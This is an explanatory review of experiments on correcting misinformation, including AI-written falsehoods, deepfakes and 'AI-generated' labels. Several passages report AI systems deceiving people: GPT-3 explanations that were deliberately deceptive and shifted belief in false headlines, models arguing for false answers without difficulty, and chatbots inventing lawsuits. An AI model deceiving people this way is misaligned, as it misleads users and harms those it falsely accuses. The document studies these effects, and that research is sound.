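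Researchers still disagree about whether corrections work on misinformation about real scientific claims. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 205 comparisons, Chan and Albarracín found that corrections of science misinformation had an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Butler and colleagues objected in a 2025 comment, *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) explain that they had combined research on belief updating, belief perseverance, debunking, correction and continued influence.

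These results are hard to average because the experiments use different comparison groups. A successful correction produces a large difference between corrected and uncorrected people, but a small one between corrected people and those who never encountered the claim. Unless analysts separate these comparisons, an average near zero could come from corrections that fail or from corrections that work very well. The dispute therefore does not show that correcting science misinformation is futile, and a pooled figure is of little use without knowing which groups it compares.

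### Retractions, alternatives and refutations

The weakest kind of correction is a retraction, which only withdraws the claim. Connor Desai and Reimers ran four versions of the fire experiment, and a retraction reliably reduced reliance on the claim about paint and gas in two of them. One of the two used open questions and the other used fixed options, so the question format does not explain the inconsistency. They suspect that a retraction's effect in this story is small and that the field's usual samples are too small to detect it every time.

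The standard remedy is to supply another cause. In two of the four versions, one group read the retraction and then a message pointing to arson. In both versions, these readers relied on the paint and gas reliably less than readers who saw no correction. The evidence that they also relied on these less than readers of the plain retraction was weak. Connor Desai and Reimers measured it with a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured an advantage for the arson message by about four to one with fixed options, but no difference by nearly three to one with open questions. The groups had between 20 and 33 people, too few to settle the matter.

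*Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) reports, in its review of earlier work, that alternative explanations sometimes fail altogether and that a credible one is often impossible to find outside the laboratory. This is a serious limitation for AI errors in particular. When the false claim is about a lawsuit that never happened, as in the case of Wolf River Electric, the only possible alternative is an account of how the false report came about.

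A refutation, unlike a retraction, explains why a claim is false. In *Debunking*, more detailed corrections had larger effects, but more of the false belief also remained afterward. Both results are correlations across experiments, so they may reflect which claims researchers chose to refute at length. For example, researchers may write longer corrections for more stubborn beliefs. The case for detail is stronger over time, because people are more likely to remember a correction that gives reasons.

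Explaining that the error came from a lie or an honest mistake had no detectable benefit over a plain correction in either of Connor Desai and Reimers's experiments on the origins of errors. In the first, the proportion who remembered the correction but still used the claim was 28% with the lie explanation, 23% with the mistake explanation and 27% with the plain correction. The van-crash story gave similarly close results of 18%, 25% and 22%. For an AI error, the equivalent explanation would be that language models sometimes invent things, and these experiments give little reason to expect that adding it to a clear denial would help much.

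### Attacking the source

*Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of giving readers a reason to distrust a source, which differs from explaining that the source lied on one occasion. The study included all the groups needed to compute the share of the misinformation's influence that remained. In the first experiment, 292 Americans each read five invented news articles. In one, a health researcher says that a blood-pressure drug also relieves the symptoms of menopause. In the correction, a gynaecologist said that this was false on the available evidence. In the discreditation, the gynaecologist instead revealed that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's maker. Some readers saw both statements and some saw neither. After a one-minute puzzle, participants rated from 0 to 10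 how much they agreed with conclusions such as that insurers should pay for the drug.

The second experiment, with 564 people, did not include a plain denial. It compared a conflict of interest with a record of false and misleading claims, and attributed the misinformation either to a person or to a media outlet. The table gives the average ratings and, in brackets, the share of the claim's effect that remained.

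| What readers saw | Experiment 1, person | Experiment 2, person | Experiment 2, media outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 4.11 | 3.90 | 4.28 |
| Claim only | 6.87 | 6.63 | 6.71 |
| Claim and denial | 4.62 (18%) | not tested | not tested |
| Claim and conflict of interest | 5.17 (38%) | 5.09 (44%) | 5.18 (37%) |
| Claim and record of false claims | not tested | 4.71 (30%) | 5.30 (42%) |
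| Claim, denial and conflict of interest | 4.17 (2%) | not tested | not tested |

Discrediting the source removed more than half of the claim's effect, a denial removed more, and the two together removed nearly all of it. The effect that remained after discrediting alone may reflect reasonable doubt, since a researcher with an undisclosed sponsor can still be right about the drug. Discrediting alone probably does less than the first experiment suggests, because every version of the correction also told readers to disregard the original information.

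Readers also distrusted other statements from a discredited source. When the source was a person, belief in its new claims averaged 5.86 after an unchallenged falsehood, 4.60 after readers learned of a conflict of interest and 4.10 after they learned of a record of false claims. Attacking a media outlet's record worked less well than attacking a person's. Ecker and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people hold outlets to a looser standard because they publish huge amounts by many writers.

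That prediction is relevant to chatbots, which also produce huge amounts of text and are most obviously open to criticism for a poor record. In an earlier experiment by Barnes and colleagues, which the 2024 paper describes, accusing a scientist of bias or fraud reduced belief in misleading claims as much as disputing the claims themselves, but calling the scientist sloppy had no effect. People usually complain that chatbots are unreliable, which is closer to sloppiness than to fraud.

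### Warnings given in advance

*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) compared two kinds of warning given before a false claim. A detailed explanation of the continued influence effect reduced readers' later reliance on the retracted claim but did not eliminate it. A general reminder that reports are not always properly checked was less effective. The notice under a chatbot's answers saying that it can make mistakes resembles the general reminder.

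Inoculation, which explains beforehand how a message may mislead, requires more effort from the reader. Buczel and colleagues inoculated half their participants before showing them the kind of invented stories usual in these experiments, and varied who delivered the retraction. They expected a retraction from a trustworthy source to reduce reliance on the false claim even without inoculation, but it did not. Inoculated participants relied on the claim less, but only if the person retracting it was both expert and trustworthy. Inoculation seems to have made readers pay attention to the quality of the correction. This makes it less useful when corrections come from strangers or another chatbot.

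Corrections given after a false claim generally work better than warnings given before it. Walter and Murphy put the average correlation at 0.38 for rebuttals and 0.16 for forewarnings. Buczel and colleagues describe a fair trade experiment by Tay and colleagues in which the same kind of material worked better after the false message than before it. Rebuttals probably work better because they can address the exact claim, while someone writing a warning has to guess what the claim will be. But an advance warning is the only help available when nobody will see the error, as in a private chat.

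### The backfire effect

For some years, experts advised educators and journalists not to repeat a myth when correcting it, because they feared that repetition would make the myth more familiar and therefore more believable than if nobody had corrected it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, trace the only clear demonstration of this effect to an unpublished manuscript by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. In that study, people read a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they misremembered a substantial proportion of the myths as facts and had a lower opinion of the vaccine than people who had not read the flyer.

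Later researchers could not reproduce the effect. Cameron and colleagues included the same flyer in a comparison of several formats and tested people a week later. All the formats reduced misconceptions, but the flyer did best, and a version that gave the facts without mentioning the myths did worst. Other experiments, including the eye-tracking study by Wong and colleagues, found that repeating a false claim while correcting it made the correction more effective.

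In three experiments with 1,718 participants, Ecker and colleagues then tested the case in which a backfire seemed most likely, a correction that introduces people to a myth they have never heard. In the first experiment, one group saw only fact-checks of obscure claims, each of which repeated a claim and marked it true or false without giving reasons. A week later, this group answered questions that drew on the claims indirectly. The researchers chose the bare format and long delay to maximize the effect of familiarity. Results varied between the experiments, but overall, people who saw the corrections did not end up with stronger misconceptions than people who had seen nothing.

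In the first experiment, about a fifth of participants did not return after the week, and the never-told group, which needed only one session, took part separately instead of being randomly assigned with the others. The sample was also smaller than the researchers intended for a four-group comparison. The experiment could have missed a very small backfire effect, but only one far smaller than people had feared.

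In 2010 Nyhan and Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq believed more strongly that the weapons had existed than conservatives who did not read it. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same pattern on 52 politically charged issues with more than 10,000 participants and found no correction that produced it. People may ignore a correction, or accept it and still use the claim in their reasoning, but they seldom end up believing the claim more.

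### How long corrections last

Most of these experiments end within an hour. The delay before the questionnaire was ten minutes in Johnson and Seifert's experiments and one minute in the discreditation experiments. If the familiarity account is right, longer delays should make people more likely to believe the false claim.

According to the 2020 backfire paper, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky followed people for up to three weeks after correcting common misconceptions. Some participants were elderly, the group in whom familiarity with a false claim should most increase belief in it. Belief in the false claims always stayed below its level before the correction. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports parallel experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Fact-checks lowered false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale,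 and most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Exposure to the misinformation had raised false beliefs by less than 0.07 points. People who saw the fact-checks therefore believed the claims much less than people who had never seen the experimenters' version, presumably because many people already half believed them.

Carey and colleagues (2022) obtained a less encouraging result with COVID-19 myths in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. Their fact-checks worked at first, but the gains did not persist in later survey waves, even among people who saw several fact-checks. Participants could encounter the same myths again between surveys during the pandemic, which makes the study a harder test than most and arguably a more realistic one. Together, the studies suggest that the effect of a correction can last for weeks, but not reliably when people keep encountering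 the false claim.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when time had passed since the false claim, or when people had encountered the claim repeatedly before the correction. Both conditions apply to someone who learns a week later that a chatbot misled her, after repeating its answer to colleagues.

### False claims about a person

Corrections often seem to work completely when the false claim is about a person's character. In the three experiments of *Did he or didn't he?*, about 900 Americans formed an impression of a man named John from 27 statements about his behaviour. Most were neutral, such as that he sang in the car. In the one damaging statement, which differed between experiments, John had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head, or cut down his neighbours' tree. Another statement was consistent with the damaging one but did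 not imply it, such as that John took his dog to a vet for a head injury. Some participants later read a retraction, and a control group read a neutral statement instead of the damaging one.

After the retraction, the false story about John still had a statistically reliable effect only in the dog experiment. About a fifth of the drop in John's likeability ratings remained in both the affair and dog experiments, but the dog story had caused twice as large a drop, so the remaining fifth was large enough to detect. In the tree experiment, people who read the retraction liked John very slightly more than the control group did. On questions that required reasoning about John's behaviour, the share of the effect that remained was 6% in the affair experiment, 12% in the dog experiment and 1% in the tree experiment.

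Pooling the three experiments, and then adding four earlier ones, did not settle whether any effect persists. The researchers suggest that the true effect may be very small. Any lasting effect seems to be larger when the accusation matches something people already believe. In a study by Thorson, a retracted claim that a politician took money from a convicted felon still hurt the politician among voters of the other party. In another, a retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression still affected how people judged a patient. Once readers see the correction, a crime that an AI system invents about an unknown private citizen might therefore harm their opinion of that person less than an invented scandal would harm their opinion of a politician they already dislike.

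### Invented events and human sources

Invented stories distort these results in both directions. Corrections look stronger than they would elsewhere because readers have no stake in the story and no earlier belief to defend. The gap between 0.48 and 0.14 in Walter and Murphy's averages indicates how much that could matter. But the stories can also exaggerate continued influence. The false claim is often the only cause the text offers, and Connor Desai and Reimers point out that participants may write it down because they can think of nothing else or suppose the experimenter wants it. A participant who remembers that the closet was empty can mention gas cylinders for either reason without being misled.

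The misinformation in these experiments nearly always comes from people or organisations that readers recognise, such as a police investigator, a doctor or a magazine. Readers encounter each source once and cannot ask it questions. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, which suggests that chatbots would be effective at correcting their own mistakes. But corrections worked worse when that source had seemed credible, which suggests that false claims from a chatbot people trust would be harder to correct.

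## Experiments that credit the same falsehood to an AI or a human

Spearing and colleagues came close to testing whether a false claim is harder to correct when it is credited to an AI. Their article on trickle-down economics influenced readers about equally under a human byline and an AI byline. A debunking removed part of that influence, but they tested it only with the AI byline. Other researchers have compared false text written by AI systems with false text written by people, or tested how an "AI-generated" label affects belief. These studies measured how persuasive a claim is before any correction, which determines how much influence a correction has to remove.

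### One article under two bylines

In their first experiment, Spearing and colleagues analysed answers from 603 American adults in six groups. Five groups read the same 529-word article supporting trickle-down economics. The header named the author as Alex Kennedy, a fictional person, for one of these groups and as ChatGPT for the other four. The instructions repeated the author's name twice in bold so that readers would notice it. The sixth group, the baseline, read about a fictional radio host's retirement. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with seven statements, such as that tax cuts for companies and high earners would ultimately benefit everyone. They then rated how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

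Readers of either version agreed with the statements more than the baseline group did. Agreement did not differ significantly between the bylines (p = 0.161).

The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article that contained fabrications. The researchers had ChatGPT write 20 misleading statements with invented experts, statistics and quotations, asked 59 other people to rate how persuasive each was, and built the article around the seven rated highest. One of the statements cites nonexistent research by an invented Professor Michael Roberts, which supposedly showed that tax incentives for technology start-ups raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. The baseline group read only the article's three neutral opening statements about economics. The article again influenced readers, and the byline again made no reliable difference (p = 0.196).

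These results are evidence against the common expectation that readers discount a claim once they know an AI made it, but weaker evidence against the opposite possibility, that an AI byline makes a claim more persuasive. The ChatGPT version had the larger effect in both experiments, by about 0.2 standard deviations. With about 100 people per group, the experiments were likely to detect only differences at least twice that size. Combining the two tests gives a p-value of roughly 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The Bayes factors in the paper favour no difference, but only by 2.5 to one in the first experiment and 3.1 to one in the second.

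### Warnings, debunking, and the two together

Spearing and colleagues tested all their remedies on the version with the ChatGPT byline. In the first experiment, one group read a passage praising AI systems before the article, to see whether extra trust would increase the article's influence. A second group first read an inoculation, which explained that AI tools absorb human biases from their training data and cannot tell accurate information from inaccurate. A third group read the article and then saw ChatGPT's own notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

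The inoculation lowered people's trust in AI-generated information. The praise and the notice had no detectable effect on trust, and none of the three changed how much readers relied on the article. For each, the data were 5.7 to 5.9 times as likely if it had no effect on reliance as if it had one.

In the second experiment, the researchers' longer inoculation warned specifically that AI tools invent statistics, quotations and studies and may attach them to real or fake experts. They also added a 77-word debunking after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, that the evidence was largely incorrect, and that critics say the theory mainly benefits the wealthy. One group received the inoculation, one the debunking and one both.

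The table shows the article's remaining influence as a percentage of its influence under the ChatGPT byline with no remedy. The percentages come from the paper's test statistics. When groups are about equal in size, as they were here, the square roots of those statistics are proportional to the differences between group averages.

| What readers saw | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT byline, no remedy | 100% | 100% |
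| Human byline, no remedy | 70% | 78% |
| ChatGPT byline and notice | 90% | not tested |
| ChatGPT byline and inoculation | 89% | 70% |
| ChatGPT byline and debunking | not tested | 57% |
| ChatGPT byline, inoculation and debunking | not tested | 24% |

The debunking reduced reliance by 0.36 standard deviations (p = 0.008), and the inoculation by 0.25, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). A direct comparison did not show that the debunking worked better than the inoculation (p = 0.41), and the Bayes factor was almost five to one in favour of no difference. The two together clearly worked better than the inoculation alone (p = 0.005), but their advantage over the debunking alone was only just significant (p = 0.047).

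After both remedies, readers no longer differed detectably from the baseline group. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, but the evidence for complete elimination is weak, with a Bayes factor of only 2.11 in favour of no remaining influence. In the table, an estimated quarter of the influence remained, and the data are compatible with anything from none to about half. The estimate for debunking alone is also imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 30% to 85% of the influence remaining.

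The inoculation's failure is harder to explain, because it did lower trust in AI. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers became more suspicious but did not know enough economics to find the flaws in the arguments. They also suggest that people may ignore such warnings because they believe they would notice misinformation.

Another possible reason is that much of the article consists of arguments, which can persuade readers regardless of who makes them. A reader who finds it plausible that rich people invest their tax savings does not need to trust ChatGPT to agree, but has to take a claim about Professor Roberts's research on trust. This could be why the inoculation removed about 30% of the influence in the second experiment, where the article relied on invented evidence, and only 11% in the first. But the second inoculation was also longer and more specific, and the gap may be noise.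 The need for trust could also explain why the accuser's credibility mattered in Hey and colleagues' waterworks experiment, where readers had only the accuser's word that a company had dumped toxic waste.

### What the missing groups leave open

The experiment had no debunked group for the claim credited to Alex Kennedy, so the 57% that survived in the ChatGPT version can't be compared with a figure for a human source. That figure could have been the same, lower or higher.

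Adding that group at the same size would not have settled the question, because Spearing and colleagues had only about 100 people in each group. Suppose a debunking reduces reliance on a human-byline article by 0.36 standard deviations and reliance on an AI-byline article by half as much. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 970 people in each of four groups, or nearly 3,900 in all, not counting a baseline group.

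Results from other experiments are a poor substitute for the missing group. In the drug experiment by Ecker, Prike and colleagues, a plain denial directly addressed a human researcher's one false claim and left 18% of the claim's effect. The debunking of the economics article was a short general statement about seven separate arguments. More specific corrections tend to work better, so this difference could easily explain why the AI errors appear about three times as persistent.

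Another problem is that many people already have an opinion about the article's subject, trickle-down economics, which economists and politicians debate. The seven statements measured agreement with a policy, so participants could endorse them without relying on the article. Comparing group averages partly deals with this, because random assignment spreads existing opinions evenly across the groups. But the debunking also included critics' arguments against the theory, so some of its effect may have come from those arguments rather than from the news that the evidence was false. A group that read only the debunking would have shown how much of the effect came from the arguments.

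Sen and Lee asked only direct questions, while Spearing and colleagues asked about conclusions that the article supports but never whether readers believed the fact-check. Some of the influence that remained after the debunking in their study may therefore come from readers who doubted the correction, which is not continued influence in the strict sense.

The name Alex Kennedy also told readers almost nothing about the author. A professor of economics or a lobbyist might have been much more or less persuasive than ChatGPT. Participants read a finished article, as they might on a news site, and did not talk to an AI system or choose to consult one. Research on advice from AI and human partners in conversation raises different issues.

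ChatGPT wrote nearly all of the text under both bylines, so any advantage of AI writing would have helped the text credited to Alex Kennedy just as much. To measure that advantage, an experiment would have to compare texts written by a model with texts written by a person.

### False text written by AI systems and by people

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*. They had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, write accurate and false tweets on eleven subjects that attract misinformation, including vaccines, climate change and the shape of the Earth. They also collected real tweets on the same subjects, and asked 697 people whether each tweet was true and whether a person or an AI had written it.

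Participants judged 11% of GPT-3's false tweets to be true, compared with 8% of the false tweets written by people. This difference is statistically reliable but small. The gap was much larger for accurate tweets, where participants recognised 84% of GPT-3's and 72% of those written by people. They could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones, and tended to assume that people had written them all.

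They also judged GPT-3's false tweets faster, in about 20 seconds rather than 23, although the tweets were no shorter. This fits the fluency account. But people might also judge a tweet quickly because it states its claim plainly, which would help them recognise accurate tweets too.

The choice of tweets limits what the comparison can show. GPT-3 produced false tweets in only 80 of 102 attempts, and the researchers used only tweets that matched their request. The human tweets came from a Twitter search, so they were not written to match GPT-3's. Many of the false tweets also repeated famous myths, such as that the Earth is flat, which most participants probably already knew were false. People have less protection against claims they have never heard, and chatbot errors often involve such claims, for example that a local company has been sued.

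According to the literature review in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Kreps and colleagues found that readers considered AI-written news articles at least as credible as human-written ones, and Goldstein and colleagues found that people could use GPT-3 to produce persuasive propaganda with little effort.

The newest evidence, from the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, shows a difference between people and models that single texts do not reveal. Human persuaders were reliably more successful when they argued for a true answer than for a false one, but large language models were not. The human persuaders did worst when they had to argue for an answer they knew to be false. Jones and colleagues suggest that people find this particularly hard, either because they struggle to think of arguments or because they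 feel uncomfortable making them. A language model can argue for a false answer without this difficulty. Truth had an advantage in conversations but not when participants received only a hint about the answer, so the advantage seems to come from the arguments themselves. If so, a model should defend a false claim better than most people would, and fewer listeners should reject the claim at the start.

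These comparisons give some reason to think that AI-written falsehoods begin with a modest advantage over human ones, at least when the writer or speaker knows that the claim is false. None of them included a correction, and nobody has used these materials to measure whether the advantage shrinks in proportion after a correction, as in case A of the earlier invented table, or outlasts it, as in case B.

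### False claims that come with explanations

An AI can also give reasons for a falsehood, which should make it harder to correct, according to the model-updating account. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how much such reasons add to the falsehood's initial effect on belief. They showed 589 Americans 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw a verdict from an AI system, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

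One false headline said the health organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation called the headline true and said the organisation was about to launch a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. Calling a false headline true, without an explanation, raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. The effects on true headlines were larger. Calling a true headline false lowered belief in it by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against the explanations, and people who said they knew the subject well were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

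For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not logically support the verdict than when it did. Explanations had raised belief by about the same amount on average. Participants apparently paid some attention to whether the reasons supported the conclusion, which fits the model-updating account. The details in an explanation may also make later correction harder. For example, a reader who learns that there was no "Abort-a-Palooza" could still believe that there was a bus tour.

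Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This difference may reflect what readers already believed rather than any special power of false reasons, because the researchers measured the size of the change in belief regardless of its direction. If people already lean towards the right answer, an honest explanation mostly confirms what they think and leaves their rating where it was, while a deceptive one has more room to change it.

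The experiment had no human comparison. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) say in an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, that it is unclear whether deceptive explanations written by people would have the same effect. That version has 1,192 participants in total, including a further group who judged trivia statements. At the end, the researchers told participants that some of the AI's feedback had been deceptive, but did not ask for new ratings. Telling participants which headlines were false and then asking them to rate the headlines again would have directly measured how much of an AI system's false explanation people still believe after a correction.

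### What an "AI-generated" label does to belief

Several governments have passed or proposed laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, that require labels on AI-generated content. These labels tell readers how a text was produced but leave them to judge whether it is true, so they are not corrections. They might still weaken a false claim's initial effect, leaving less for a later correction to undo.

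In the largest direct test with persuasive text, attributing a message to an AI instead of a human had almost no effect on how much it persuaded people. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had GPT-4o write messages on four policies that few people feel strongly about, such as paying college athletes. They showed one message to each of 1,601 Americans and attributed it to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. Participants rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after reading. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). They moved about as much as people who saw no label.

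Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. The experiment found no clear difference in persuasion between the AI label and no label, and it was large enough to show that the label could plausibly have reduced persuasion by at most 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the messages' effect. This is the relevant comparison for labelling laws, because most proposals would leave human-written text unlabelled. Even without a label, 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had.

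The AI label reduced persuasion only among older participants, by about 3 points compared with the human label. The messages were factually accurate because the researchers corrected any errors before using them. The result shows that labels barely affect how much a good argument persuades people. An AI label might do more to weaken a false claim that depends on trust in its source. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, adds that the data come from 2024 and that attitudes to AI can change quickly.

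Gallegos et al. and Spearing et al. reached the same conclusion with different designs, but found small differences in opposite directions. The AI byline was slightly less persuasive than that of a human policy expert and slightly more persuasive than that of an unknown person, Alex Kennedy. Readers may give an AI system about as much weight as a competent stranger.

Other studies have found a penalty for AI labels, often when they asked people to rate a text or its author. In one experiment summarised in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), participants who were told that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent, but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. In another, people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, particularly compared with those attributed to a human expert. Gallegos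 and colleagues point out that such ratings do not reliably predict whether a message changes anyone's mind. Similarly, Spearing and colleagues' inoculated readers trusted AI less but still relied on its article.

Labels on news headlines affect belief more clearly, whether or not the news is true. Altay and Gilardi found that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true. According to Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, this happened because readers assumed an AI had made up the whole story. A headline gives readers no argument to assess, so the source matters more than it does in a persuasive message.

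The effect of a general warning can also depend on readers' politics. Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kreps and colleagues added a disclaimer that an article might contain misleading and AI-generated content. Democrats who saw the disclaimer found a story that suited their politics less credible, but it didn't affect how credible they found an unwelcome story. Among Republicans the pattern was reversed.

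### When the label makes false posts more credible

In an experiment in China, labelling posts as AI-generated had the opposite of its intended effect. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn articles from an official rumour-debunking site into eight short posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. Four were accurate and four repeated the rumours, on subjects such as food safety and eye disease. Each post appeared at random with or without a line of red text at the top labelling it as AI-generated, and 433 adults rated its credibility on a five-point scale.

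Without labels, readers found the accurate posts about 0.8 points more credible than the false ones. The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.7, so the false posts scored very slightly higher.

The researchers suggest that readers think of machines as objective, so the AI label made invented facts seem more solid but accurate explanations seem cold and less trustworthy. They also note that public attitudes to AI in China are relatively favourable. Some of their data support the suggestion about objectivity. For posts about food, the label raised the credibility of false claims by 1.42 points among people with relatively mild reservations about AI and by 0.69 among people with stronger ones. The researchers did not find this difference for posts about disease.

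The way the posts were chosen could also explain this result. Before the experiment, the researchers selected false posts that test readers rated between 1.5 and 2.5 and accurate posts that they rated above 3.5, which left false posts plenty of room to rise and accurate ones more room to fall. A label that made readers less sure of their own judgement would pull both ratings towards the middle and produce much the same pattern. With only four false posts, the result may also depend on which rumours were used. It conflicts with the headline studies and needs repeating, in China and elsewhere, before anyone treats it as a general effect of labels.

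### Labels on pictures

Labels have a more consistent effect on AI-generated pictures. In two experiments, Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Labels of several kinds lowered belief in the post's main claim by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. Participants answered the belief questions after an unrelated task, so the effect did not depend on having the label in view.

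Pictures and texts persuade people for different reasons, which could explain the contrast with Gallegos and colleagues' result. A realistic picture persuades people because it seems to record something that happened, and learning that an AI made it removes that reason. This is an undercutting correction in Pollock's sense. Learning that an AI wrote a policy argument removes very little of the argument's force, because the argument doesn't depend on anyone having witnessed an event.

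The label's wording also mattered. In the first experiment, a label saying that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and one saying that someone had altered, manipulated or fabricated it lowered belief by 0.27. In the second, the largest reduction, 0.34, came from a label saying that AI had generated the image and that the image could mislead people. Even this label did not say that the event shown had never happened. Because the comparison group also saw the post, the experiments measure how much a label lowers belief but not how much of the image's influence remains.

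## Experiments with deepfakes that viewers were told were fake

A label identifying a picture as AI-made leaves open whether the event it shows happened. In a stricter test, psychologists have told viewers outright that a deepfake video is fake, then asked them about the person it shows or accuses. If viewers accept the warning, the video no longer gives them a reason to believe the accusation. The warnings made viewers less sure, but in the experiments that allow the calculation, between about a third and two thirds of the video's effect on their judgement remained.

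### A confession nobody made

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, report three experiments. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute clip of John Carter, a fictional local government official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar. He says that he took a cash bribe, that the police can't prove it, and that the money is in a safety deposit box in Jersey. The researchers filmed an actor in the role, then used face-swapping software to make a second version with another actor's face. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

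Before the clip, some participants read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read a generic warning that only asked them to be aware that deepfakes exist. Both warnings explained the term. After watching, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The midpoint was labelled "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone with no evidence.

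The first experiment, with 175 people, had only two groups. Viewers of the fake who had read the specific warning gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. Nobody saw the fake without a warning, so the result shows that some influence remained but not how much the warning had removed. The second experiment, with 275 people, added a group that saw the fake without a warning. It also showed the real video with the same warnings, and everyone rated on the same scale whether they thought the video was a deepfake.

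| Warning before the video | Guilt, fake video | Share of effect remaining | "Is it a deepfake?", fake video | Guilt, real video | "Is it a deepfake?", real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 100% | 0.27 | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 42% | 0.18 | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 37% | 1.88 | 1.29 | 0.97 |

The control group's average guilt rating was −0.29. The fake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so 37% of the effect remained. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, and the paper's test statistics imply a plausible range of about 10% to 65% for that share.

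The average also combines viewers who still relied on the video with viewers who did not. After the specific warning, 47% still judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 87% of those who saw no warning and 10% of the control group. Measured by the share of viewers instead of rating points, about half of the video's effect remained.

The generic warning did not make people more likely to think the video was fake, yet it reduced their guilt ratings almost as much as the specific warning did. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that it made people unsure about video in general. People may also have guessed what the experiment was about and answered cautiously. Viewers can lower their guilt ratings without concluding that the video is fake, so the drop after a specific warning may not come entirely from people believing that warning.

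Warnings also weakened the effect of the real confession. When the researchers falsely flagged the real video as a deepfake, the average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning. Someone caught on camera can therefore escape some of the blame by calling the recording fake, an advantage legal scholars call the liar's dividend. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings and against flagging a video unless it is certain to be fake.

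The third experiment, run in September 2024 with 223 people in the UK, used a different kind of accusation and newer technology. In the video, a fictional vegan influencer named Amelia Palmer admits to her followers that someone saw her eating a burger. The researchers generated the fake with AI from a three-minute recording of the actor telling an unrelated story. Viewers who read the specific warning rated the claim that she had been seen eating a burger at 1.04 on average, compared with 2.00 for those who saw the real video without a warning.

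This experiment had no control group, so nobody can calculate the share of the video's effect that remained after the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky compared the warned group with the midpoint of the scale, but viewers may not have started there. In the transcripts published with *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the paper, Amelia opens by mentioning "the rumours and the whispers" about her. A viewer who knows that the apology is fake might still suppose that somebody invented it because of a rumour.

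### Viewers who believed the warning

Viewers who doubted the warning could reasonably be influenced by the video, so Clark and Lewandowsky also looked separately at those who said that it was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said this. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for all warned viewers, and 54% of them still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in the video. In the second experiment, 47 viewers who had seen either warning said that the video was a deepfake. They averaged 0.43, which leaves about 30% of the video's effect. In the third, the 30 warned viewers who said that it was a deepfake averaged 0.67, and half of them relied on the video.

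These results come closest to showing continued influence in the strict sense. But Clark and Lewandowsky appear to have counted anyone who rated the video above the midpoint as believing it was fake, including people who answered "maybe yes". Someone can consistently think that the video may be fake and that Carter may be guilty. The analysis also compares a self-selected group with a randomly assigned one.

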